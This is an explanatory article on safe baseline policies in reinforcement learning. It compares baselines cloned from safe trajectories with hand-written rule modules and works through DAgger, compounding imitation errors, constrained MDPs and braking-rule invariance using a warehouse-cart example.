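# Safe baseline policies for reinforcement learning: cloned from safe trajectories or written as rules

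## What a safe baseline policy is and what it is used for

A safe baseline policy is a controller that people trust not to cause harm, though it may not do its task as well as possible. Engineers use one when they want to improve a machine by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. Trial and error can cause collisions, and the baseline limits how much of it the machine has to do. Researchers also call the baseline the backup policy, the fallback, the policy prior or the behaviour policy, and at a web company it is usually the production system.

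An imaginary warehouse cart carries goods from shelves to packing stations. It can drive at 2 m/s and must not hit anything. Its baseline policy makes 50 deliveries an hour. The best policy that never hits anything would make 60, but nobody knows that policy yet.

### Why a learner does harm before it does good

The cart's state at each moment consists of its position, speed, load and whatever its sensors detect nearby. In each state it takes an action, such as braking or steering left. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or, more generally, a probability to each possible action. After every action, the cart receives a numerical reward, here 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode, say an hour of driving, and the horizon is the episode's number of steps. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps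 ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance, this setup is a Markov decision process.

The learner is the policy that reinforcement learning is improving. Its performance gap is its expected return minus the baseline's on the same task. For the cart, a learner that stays safe can reach a gap of at most 10 deliveries an hour.

To get there, it has to try actions the baseline does not take. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. If the cart chooses an action ten times a second and ε is 5%, it acts randomly about every two seconds while moving among shelves at up to 2 m/s. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this kind of exploration can make a hovering helicopter crash constantly.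 They also point out that, whatever the value of ε, a learner with no prior knowledge has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. Their own method adds small random perturbations to a baseline's actions. If the perturbations are set to zero, the machine never crashes but cannot discover anything better than the baseline.

The harm need not be physical. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) studies search engines that learn from clicks, which show users poor rankings early in learning. The paper notes that production systems have made only limited use of such learning methods.

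Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem ill-posed without it, because nobody can certify a policy as safe while knowing nothing about how the environment responds. A safe baseline policy is one form this knowledge can take.

### Safety cost and the constrained problem

Subtracting points for collisions can reduce them, but the learner may still accept a collision in exchange for enough extra reward. In the helicopter contest of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, a crash carried a huge negative reward, so the entry with the highest total must also have kept crashes down, as García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But if a cart earns one point per delivery and loses 100 per collision, a policy that makes 8 more deliveries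 an hour than a collision-free policy and collides once in 50 hours finishes 300 points ahead.

The usual alternative keeps harm in a separate account. The safety cost is a second signal, here 1 whenever the cart hits something and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost over an episode. The task is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

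where d is a limit that people choose. A Markov decision process with such a cost and limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat it as the field's standard formulation. If there are several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost and its own limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, like the separation because it stops a learner from buying reward with harm. They also spell out an asymmetry: a learner may perform poorly while it learns, but it has to respect the cost limit in every single episode.

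Stating the limit does not enforce it, though. A popular family of algorithms trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, then adjusts the penalty weight λ by the rule λ ← λ + η(C(π) − d), where η is a small step size. The weight rises only when the current policy is over the limit, so the cart's collisions happen before the correction. Vignola and colleagues complain that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may break the constraint before then. A baseline is most useful during this period before convergence.

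### Three things people mean by "safe"

García and Fernández's survey defines safe reinforcement learning as learning that must ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". That "and/or" causes a good deal of confusion. For the safety constraint alone, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) found seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three meanings of "safe" are enough for work with baselines, provided they are kept distinct.

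In the strictest sense, a safe policy never leaves a safe set of states chosen by the designers. For the cart, this set contains every state in which it is touching nothing. A state in the set can still lead to a collision. A cart moving at 2 m/s, 20 cm from a shelf, is touching nothing, but to stop in time it would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than its wheels can grip. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set from which a given policy will go on satisfying them. A set that a policy never leaves is called invariant under that policy. Where chance plays a large part, designers often require only that the policy stay inside the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

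The CMDP instead limits the expected cost, which is different from limiting the probability of an unsafe step. Suppose one cart has a single bump in one shift out of ten, and another has ten bumps in one shift out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 bumps a shift, so they either both meet a limit on expected cost or both exceed it. Yet the chance of any bump during a shift is 10% for the first cart and 1% for the second. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A tight limit on the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but a limit on the probability does little to limit the expected number. For this reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended their training algorithm in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* so that it could take a limit on the probability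 of collision directly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show that a policy can meet a limit on average damage and still exceed it in many episodes. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the rule is "never more than 5 units of damage", the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If the rule is "5 units of damage on average", the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its expected damage is exactly 5, but one episode in six ends with no damage, about a third end with more than 5 units, and about 13% with more than 10. This policy is optimal for the average constraint, so the high-damage episodes don't come from a failure in learning.

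The remaining meaning of "safe" concerns reward rather than harm. A learner is safe if it does not earn much less than the system already in place. Jagerman and colleagues require the learner's average reward so far to be at least the baseline's at every round. A looser version, the conservative constraint, lets the running total fall short by a set fraction. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explicitly applies its notion of safety to whole policies rather than to states and actions. This is sensible for a search engine, where no ranking of documents is a catastrophe and the main worry is average quality, but it is not enough for a cart. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes this point about "safe policy improvement", a family of methods that guarantee, with high probability, a policy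 at most slightly worse than the baseline. These methods assume that the baseline is safe but do not guarantee that the new policy is safe.

Four policies for the cart show how the meanings come apart. Let the limit d be 0.01 collisions an hour.

| Policy | Deliveries an hour | Collisions | Never hits anything? | Expected cost within limit? | Earns at least as much as the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
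| Baseline | 50 | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Parked cart | 0 | none | yes | yes | no |
| Hurried learner | 58 | one in 200 hours | no | yes | yes |
| Reckless learner | 65 | one in 10 hours | no | no | yes |

The hurried learner is safe under two of the three definitions, even though it hits something about ten times in a working year of 2,000 hours. It fails the third, "must not hit anything", which is the definition that applies to the cart.

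### The baseline's four jobs

In their work on exploration, García and Fernández assume that a baseline policy can demonstrate the task safely, can suggest a passable action when the learner is in an unfamiliar state, and performs far below optimal, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Other authors have different requirements. Across the literature, baselines are used for four purposes, and a policy can be good for one and useless for another.

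A safe baseline can be the starting point for learning. The learner begins as a copy of the baseline and then changes, so the cart makes about 50 deliveries in its first hour rather than none. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, if the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with high probability any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the errors in their estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that level over the updates, and the machine runs an unsafe policy until it gets there.

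As a fallback, the baseline takes over when the learner's next action looks too risky. Wendl and colleagues use their conservative policies this way during every run. A fallback has to handle more situations than a starting point for learning does, because a policy that is safe from the loading dock may not prevent a crash when it takes over a cart at full speed just short of a shelf. The baseline has to take over while it can still avoid the crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that a baseline known to be safe only from the initial state can still serve as a fallback if the intervention rule allows only actions that are no more dangerous than the baseline's own.

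The baseline can also constrain the learner, which may depart from it only slightly, or only where there is good evidence. This matters most when the learner works from recorded data and cannot try actions out. It must then extrapolate to estimate the value of actions that are rare in the data, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how the resulting errors can spread through the rest of the learning. One remedy, which Galesloot and colleagues build on, keeps the baseline's probabilities for any action that appears too few times in the data.

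Finally, the baseline is used to judge new policies. It makes 50 deliveries an hour, and the operators should want good evidence before they believe that the learner makes more. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) sets a strict rule that a new policy should be adopted only if one can certify, with high probability, that it outperforms the baseline. A baseline used only for comparison does not have to be safe in the strict sense. A cart that made 50 deliveries an hour and hit a shelf every day would still work for comparing output, but nobody should use it as a fallback.

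### Two ways to build one

One way to get a safe baseline policy is to imitate drivers or controllers that did no harm. Their behaviour is recorded as trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions taken in them, and a model learns by supervised learning to repeat the recorded action in each state. This is called behaviour cloning, and the resulting baseline is a clone. For the cart, the data might be some months of logs from human drivers, excluding shifts in which anyone hit anything. Behaviour cloning doesn't require anyone to put into words what a careful driver does, and the cart stands still during training.

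A baseline can also be a rule module, which people write as explicit rules or as a classical controller. The rules might be to follow the marked route, slow down at crossings, and stop if something is in the way. The module need not be optimal, and García and Fernández remark that a suboptimal controller is often easier to produce than an optimal one. They used automatic controllers as the baselines in their experiments. Their algorithm clones the controller before trying to improve on it, so the two approaches can be combined. Some baselines are neither clones nor rules, such as the policies that Wendl and colleagues train cautiously in a simulator or on old data before the real machine moves.

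## Cloning a baseline from trajectories known to be safe

Building a clone takes five steps. Engineers define what counts as a safe trajectory, discard the logs that don't qualify, and fit a policy to the rest. They then add a way to detect states unlike those in the logs, and test the clone's driving under supervision before relying on it. Only the fitting is routine. Most of the difficulty arises because the clone eventually reaches states that the careful drivers in the logs did not.

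### Choosing the logs

A test that checks only for collisions during the shift also passes a driver who took a corner too fast without crashing. Engineers can make the test stricter by adding a safety cost for near misses, for instance whenever the cart's stopping distance exceeds the free space ahead of it. They also have to decide when the end of a recording counts as a violation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a physical failure as a violation but not a recording that ran out of time. They keep every trajectory whose total cost is at most 10, then train the clone on the 20% of those with the highest return. Ranking by return keeps the clone from imitating drivers who are safe because they hardly move.

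Filtering trajectories by outcome keeps the lucky ones as well as the careful ones. Suppose a reckless driver has a collision in 5% of her shifts. The filter removes those shifts and keeps the other 95%, from which the clone learns to take corners as recklessly as she does. Dropping all the shifts of any driver with a recorded collision is cruder, but it removes more of the reckless driving.

Even a perfect record proves less than one might expect. If each trajectory has an accident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n trajectories is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

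p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So after 1,000 trajectories without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 0.3%. If each trajectory is one shift, ten carts that each work 250 shifts a year could still average seven or eight accidents a year. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 shifts without an accident.

The calculation also makes assumptions that most logs don't meet. It treats shifts as independent trials, but a thousand shifts by the same four drivers in the same quiet season are not independent. The count must also include discarded logs. If the engineers removed 20 shifts with accidents to arrive at 1,000 clean ones, the accident rate is 20 in 1,020, or about 2%. This is the drivers' rate, and the logs don't establish the clone's.

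### Fitting the policy

The usual way to fit the clone is maximum likelihood. Let π_θ(a | s) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to action a in state s, and let sₜⁱ and aₜⁱ be the state and action at step t of trajectory i. The training program looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ).

This is the log loss. A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the clone gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common choice is a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. Each step then adds (a − μ(s))²/2σ² + log σ, up to a constant, so fitting the mean amounts to minimising squared error. Wang and Zhang train their clone this way and use the mean as its action when it runs.

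Engineers have to test a clone in closed loop, letting it steer and respond to the results, because its actions determine which states it meets next. Its accuracy at predicting actions in logs held back from training is weak evidence of how well it will drive. In a preliminary experiment, García and Fernández recorded 100 episodes of a controller hovering a simulated helicopter, a total of 600,000 state-action pairs. Their clone, which looked up the nearest recorded state and repeated its action, crashed the helicopter continually, although the controller it copied did not. For a cart, engineers would run closed-loop tests in a simulator first, then in a real aisle with someone's hand on the stop button.

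### How small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation breaks this assumption because the clone's actions influence the states it later encounters.

Suppose the clone departs from what the driver would do with probability ε = 0.001 per step in states the drivers visit. At ten actions a second, one minute of driving is 600 steps. If departures are independent, the chance of at least one in that minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

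What a departure costs depends on whether the clone can recover. In the worst case it cannot. The cart drifts out of the part of the aisle that the logs cover, has no useful data there, and gets every later step wrong. Let a wrong step cost at most one unit. The chance of any departure in T steps is at most Tε, and an episode with a departure costs at most T extra units, so the expected extra cost is at most

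Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 600 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 360 units out of a possible 600. It is somewhat loose because it counts the full 600 even for a departure in the final second. Counting only the steps from the first departure onwards gives about 149 units under the same independence assumption. The growth with T² is real, though. Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic bound, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state process in which the step from per-step error to total loss cannot be improved.

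The estimated loss is much smaller if the clone can get back on course. Let μ be the largest drop in expected future reward that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wobble loses the cart at most 5 units before it is back in the middle of the aisle, the estimate is μTε = 5 × 600 × 0.001, or 3 units. But a clone can only recover if it has learned how, and careful drivers seldom wobble, so their logs contain few recoveries.

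### DAgger and the expert on call

An algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing recoveries. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it. The engineers train a first clone and let it run. For every state it visits, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken there. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new clone on the whole collection, and repeat. In early rounds the expert can share the controls. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes it, the policy that gathers the data in round t is

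πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ,

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current clone, and βₜ is the expert's share.

With enough rounds, the clone's error becomes small in the states it visits itself, and the loss grows with μT instead of T². According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger also needs far less training data than plain cloning to perform satisfactorily.

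DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can choose the correct action in states that he or she did not steer into. This is awkward for people, since a driver looking at a recording of a cart at an odd angle has to name a steering correction without feeling the cart respond. An expert program can label any number of states, but then the engineers already have a baseline and need a reason to clone it. DAgger also lets half-trained clones control the system, which a safe baseline is meant to avoid. For a real cart, the early rounds should take place in a simulator or under a supervisor who can take over.

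### When the log loss is enough

Foster and colleagues argue that plain cloning can perform better than the quadratic bound suggests. If the driver and the clone start from the same state and face the same chance events, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in the episode is therefore the same whichever of them is steering, and the drivers' logs provide information about it. The clone loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R, the range of the total reward, in an episode with one. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement.

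Minimising the log loss drives this chance down as the number of trajectories n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the episode. Let Π be the set of policies that the fitting can choose from. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If the logarithm were 20, 16,000 logged episodes would keep the chance of any departure below 1%, whether an episode lasted 600 steps or 6,000. The corresponding term is much bigger for a large neural network, so the formula is more useful for seeing how error scales than for certifying a particular cart. The argument also applies to harm. If the clone never departs from a deterministic driver during a shift, it collides only if the driver would have, so the extra chance of a collision is at most the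 chance of a departure.

The conditions matter a good deal for clones of people. The expert has to be one of the policies in Π. A driver who slows down because he hears a forklift behind the shelves is outside Π if the cart has no microphone. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert is outside Π, the factor T can return, depending on how the mismatch is measured. The clone must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural policies do. If each step has its own parameters, the loss can again grow quadratically when rewards arrive at every step.

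The fast rate also requires a deterministic expert. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of trajectories needed grows as T². Logs pooled from a dozen drivers with different habits look much like logs from a random expert, even if each driver is perfectly consistent.

Under their conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that queries the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better on every problem. They still expect querying to help in practice, for reasons mostly unrelated to the horizon. In one example they construct, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the next step. DAgger learns the correction quickly, while an algorithm restricted to logs has to learn the difficult first action.

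Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They cloned neural-network experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, and the clone's loss did not grow noticeably as episodes became longer. The loss did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complicated expert. Each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the expert was in Π. There is no such guarantee when the expert is a human driver.

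### Continuous actions

A further problem is that the argument for the log loss gives nothing useful when the action is a real number, such as a steering angle. A clone that chooses among "left", "straight" and "right" can match the driver exactly for a whole minute, but one that outputs an angle will differ from the driver at practically every step. An angle of 4.36 degrees counts as a disagreement if the driver's was 4.37, so the chance of any disagreement is close to 1.

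*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that exponential growth in a clone's errors is a real problem, not just a product of the proof technique. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that disturbances die away exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. These conditions are about as favourable to cloning as possible. Yet for some families of such problems, every smooth, deterministic clone has an error in operation that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. As an illustration of exponential growth, a one-millimetre deviation that grows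 by 1% a step reaches about 39 centimetres after 600 steps.

The proof uses two systems and an expert for each. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not reveal which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly. A clone that imitates well has to act, and in one of the two systems its small errors then compound. If the system can be unstable without control, as a hovering helicopter is, no method that has only recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

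Simchowitz and colleagues tested several cloned policies on a difficult stable system. Cloning with squared error did badly. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy, because the errors did not accumulate. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the squared-error clone. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between, improved the results further. The theorem does not cover diffusion policies or action chunking.

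These results are consistent with the experiments of Foster and colleagues, whose walking robot also had continuous actions. A worst-case theorem shows that cloning does badly on some systems, and the walker was evidently not one of them. Nobody knows in advance whether a new machine is, which is another reason to test it in closed loop for as long as it will actually run.

The remedies only partly suit a safe baseline. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the lower bound and studies two remedies, action chunking and exploratory data collection. Simchowitz and colleagues executed chunks of four and eight actions. On the cart, eight actions last 0.8 seconds, and at full speed the cart travels 1.6 metres in that time without responding to anything that steps into the aisle. Exploratory data may suit a cart better.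 Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded trajectories are spread widely enough over the states. Careful drivers who keep to the middle of the aisle produce narrow data, so somebody has to ask them to start from awkward positions, at low speed, and record how they recover.

### Noticing unfamiliar states

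A neural network produces an action for every state, however strange, and gives no warning when it is guessing. PI-SRL, the method García and Fernández built around a baseline, avoids this by storing the clone as a list of examples. Each example, or case, consists of a state sᵢ, the action aᵢ to take there, and an estimate V(sᵢ) of the return from that state. The list is the case base. When the machine reaches a state s, the program finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance. The risk function is then

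ϱ(s) = 0 if the nearest case lies within a distance θ, and 1 otherwise.

In a known state, where the risk is 0, the machine takes the stored action. In an unknown state, the baseline controller takes over until the machine returns to a known state. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline is running.

The case base starts empty, so every state is unknown at first and the baseline chooses every action. The program stores each of these actions as a new case. As the case base grows, the clone takes over more of the steps, and after 40 to 50 episodes of a car-parking task it was choosing nearly all the actions. When the case base exceeds its size limit, the program deletes the least-used cases. As in DAgger, new cases come from states that the clone's own actions have led to, but here the baseline chooses an action only when the state is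 unfamiliar, and that action is then carried out.

The four tasks were parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter and running a company in a business simulator. García and Fernández compared this way of cloning with storing every case. The figures are average rewards per episode, except for the company, where they are profits.

| Task | Baseline | Clone | Clone that stores every case |
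|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 4.75 | almost the same, no collisions | similar |
| Pole balancing | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, usually drops the pole or leaves the track |
| Helicopter hovering | −78,036 | −85,130, no crashes | crashes consistently |
| Business simulator | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

Once the clone works, PI-SRL tries to improve it. The program first runs the clone to estimate V for each case. Then, in known states, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. After each episode it checks whether the total reward came within 5% of the best so far. If not, it discards the episode. If so, it adds the cases from unknown states to the list, and for each known state it computes

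δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. If δ is positive, the noisy action turned out better than expected and replaces the stored one. García and Fernández advise starting with a very small σ, which they call the risk parameter, and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high.

In car parking, noise of σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved the clone only slightly. At σ = 0.09, the car found a shorter way round an obstacle and averaged about 6.1 points a trial, but it had 79 collisions in 500 trials. Ten times that much noise led to more collisions and less reward. In the pole task, runs at the best-performing noise level produced 243 failures over 12,000 trials, about half of them in the first 4,000. The known region then shrank towards states far from any failure, with the pole upright in the middle of the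 track.

The helicopter task gave the most encouraging result. A medium noise level caused no crashes in 5,000 episodes and brought the average to about −36,000, less than half the baseline's loss. A higher level brought it to about −15,000 but caused some crashes. The method that had won the 2009 helicopter competition did slightly better, at about −14,000, but crashed considerably more often. In the business simulator, medium noise caused no bankruptcies, while the highest profits came with a higher level that caused a few. In most of the tasks, some improvement was possible without accidents, but achieving the largest gains involved some accidents.

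All of this happened in simulation. In one test, García and Fernández took the parking clone that had never failed and tripled the random disturbance to the steering. The car then collided repeatedly, even with no exploration noise and with the baseline still taking over in unknown states. Their statement that cloning alone is completely safe therefore holds only while the machine behaves as it did when they collected the cases.

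The distance test treats every known state as free of risk, because the method assumes that states leading to damage lie outside the known region. García and Fernández leave the detection of known states that lead straight to failure for future work. Euclidean distance also combines unrelated quantities. Without rescaling, a cart one metre further along a familiar aisle and a cart going one metre per second faster are both one unit away from the logs, though the first is probably fine and the second may not be. If the clone copies human drivers, there may be no controller to hand back to. The cart then needs a simpler response, such as braking and calling a person, and braking has to be safe wherever the alarm goes off.

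### Learning from logs that contain accidents

Filtering discards the logs that contain accidents. Two methods from 2026 use those logs and differ in how much labelling they require.

Wang and Zhang's Monotone Viability Learning needs a safety cost for every recorded step. Its aim is to find the viable states, those from which some policy can avoid violations for ever. It starts with K₀, the set of states that violate nothing now, and repeatedly computes

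Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads surely back into Kₖ.

The state in which the cart is 20 cm from a shelf and moving at 2 m/s is in K₀, but it drops out within a few rounds because the cart can no longer avoid the shelf. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the shrinking sets converge to exactly the set of viable states.

They have only recordings, so they train a neural classifier in each round. A recorded step counts as a success if it caused no violation and ended in the previous round's set. The training loss weights successes much more heavily than failures. A state where most drivers crashed can still be viable if some got through, so the method keeps any state with an estimated success rate of at least 10%. A state removed by mistake can never come back, and its removal makes the states that lead to it look worse. The method therefore also keeps any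 state from which the recording continued safely for the required number of steps.

The clone learns only from the filtered trajectories, but two other networks, trained on all the data, score its actions. If both scores are at least 0.99, the program takes the clone's action. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine random variations on it and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

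On a simple steering problem, where Wang and Zhang could compute the viable states numerically, their method misclassified 0.42% of the non-viable states as viable. They also ran it on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. It stayed within the limit on all of them but still incurred some cost, averaging about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, where cost represents collisions and leaving the road.

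On the eight robot tasks, the clone earned the highest return when run without the check, but its cost came close to the limit of 10. The filter had admitted trajectories with costs of up to 10, and the clone roughly reproduced them. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost gave a lower return than the full method and, surprisingly, a higher cost. Wang and Zhang's guarantee for the learned sets assumes deterministic transitions and classifier errors within set limits, so it doesn't certify the policy that runs.

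*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) requires much less labelling. It assumes a large set of trajectories that all do the task well, with safety costs ranging from low to high, and a small set that people have marked as bad. Neither set has rewards or costs attached to its steps. For example, a warehouse might have two years of logs and fifty incident reports.

A cost model learns to give each step a number between 0 and 1, so that marked trajectories receive higher totals than unmarked ones. If C(N) is the discounted total for a marked trajectory and C(U) the total for an unmarked one, the model takes the probability that N is the worse of the two to be

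exp C(N) / (exp C(N) + exp C(U)),

and training raises this probability. Some unmarked trajectories are in fact just as bad, but on average they are better, and Burnwal and colleagues found the comparison reliable enough. A second part of the training pulls together the model's internal descriptions of steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory. The policy then minimises the cloning loss plus a penalty:

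−E[log π(a | s)] + α · E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))],

where Q is the total cost that the model predicts from the starting state s₀. The weight α rises when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles or forbidden areas. Cloning the whole mixed collection gave high returns and high costs. OSIL kept returns high and reduced costs to about the level of a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. The marked set normally held 50 trajectories. When they cut it to 20, 10 and then 5 in one navigation task, safety gradually worsened, but OSIL still outperformed the other methods.

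When Burnwal and colleagues filled the marked set with a mixture of dangerous trajectories and merely unsuccessful ones, none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy. The few dangerous examples no longer stood out among the many ways to do a task badly. They also warn that a policy may fail to avoid any kind of harmful behaviour missing from the marked set. For example, a model trained on fifty reports of carts clipping shelves would learn very little about people stepping out from between the shelves.

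### Why a clone does not inherit safety

Even when the logs contain only safe driving, the clone is a different policy from the drivers'. If it draws steering angles from a normal distribution, every angle has some probability density, including angles no driver has ever used. Policies that choose from a list of actions usually have the same property, because their standard output layer gives every action a probability above zero. The log loss depends only on the probability the clone gives to recorded actions, not on how it distributes the rest. If 0.1% goes to "full speed ahead" and the cart samples its actions ten times a second, it will pick that action about once every 100 seconds.

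Using the mean action avoids sampling but can average safe actions into an unsafe one. Suppose half the drivers pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. The steering angle with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which steers the car toward the pillar, although no driver in the data did this. To prevent this, engineers can fit a distribution with more than one peak or add a filter that blocks actions without support in the logs.

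Such a filter still can't show where danger begins. If drivers in two warehouses always stay at least 50 cm from the shelves, the logs can be identical even though a cart could safely pass at 20 cm in one warehouse but would hit pallets that stick out by 30 cm in the other. No algorithm that uses only those logs can distinguish the warehouses, however many shifts the logs cover. Somebody has to supply the missing information by measuring the pallets, adding records of carts that hit them, or writing down a minimum distance.

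## Writing a baseline as rules

Engineers write that minimum distance into a rule module instead of inferring it from what drivers did. They first state the hazard in terms that a program can check, such as "never touch anything while moving" rather than "drive carefully". They then decide the worst conditions to allow for, such as the most slippery floor and the slowest brakes. Next they look for a set of harmless states in which the cart always has some action that keeps it inside the set, and they write a rule that takes such an action whenever another choice might take the cart out of it. They test the rule on the machine and, if possible, verify it by proof. They also need a resting state, usually a standstill, where the machine can wait for as long as necessary. In practice they often choose this state early, since the set typically consists of the states from which the machine can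 still reach it.

Choosing the worst case that the rules must handle takes the most judgement. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) recommends treating uncertain quantities as if an adversary chose them, within limits set by domain knowledge, law and regulation. For example, designers might assume that people near a robot are actively trying to defeat its safety measures. The limits are essential because a cart that had to allow for a person appearing anywhere at any moment could never move.

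### Why the machine never leaves the set

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety controller in a way that makes the proof very short. Let S be the safe set, and let K be the set of states in which the rule allows at least one action. Write F(s, u) for all the states that could follow when the machine takes action u in state s. The rule is a safety controller if

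K ⊆ S, and F(s, u) ⊆ K for every s in K and every action u that the rule allows there.

If the machine starts in K, the rule allows at least one action, and every state that can follow is also in K. The same is true at every later step, so K is invariant: the machine never leaves it. Since K lies inside S, the machine never leaves S either. Jin and colleagues let both sets change over time, which allows for obstacles that move in a known way.

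This guarantees safety in the strictest sense, with no probability of failure, but only if F contains everything that can happen. The proof also doesn't show that the machine gets anything done. If K contains only the parked cart, the rule is safe but useless. Most of the work is finding a K large enough for the machine to do its job, and Jin and colleagues assume that one is given.

### The cart's braking rule

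Suppose the hazard is hitting something that stands still. Let d be the gap ahead of the cart, v its speed, b its braking in m/s², and ρ the reaction time between noticing an obstacle and starting to brake. Define the margin

h = d − v²/(2b),

which is the gap minus the distance the cart needs once its brakes are on. While the cart brakes, d shrinks by v metres a second. The braking distance v²/(2b) also shrinks by v metres a second, because v falls at the rate b. The margin therefore stays constant, and if it was at least zero when braking began, the cart stops before it touches anything. During the reaction time the margin shrinks by vρ. So the cart has to order the brakes on as soon as the gap falls to

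vρ + v²/(2b).

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 s and braking of 1 m/s², this is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 m.

Suppose the floor is now wet from mopping, which halves the braking to 0.5 m/s². The cart needs 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 m to stop, but it still follows its rule and brakes only when the gap is down to 2.5 m. It travels half a metre before the brakes respond, slows over the remaining two metres, and hits the shelf at about 1.4 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumed the dry-floor value of b, which is wrong here.

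A longer braking distance helps only if the cart's sensors can detect obstacles that far away. If their range is only 2.5 m, the engineers have to lower the speed instead. Solving 0.25v + v² = 2.5 gives about 1.46 m/s, which is 27% slower than before.

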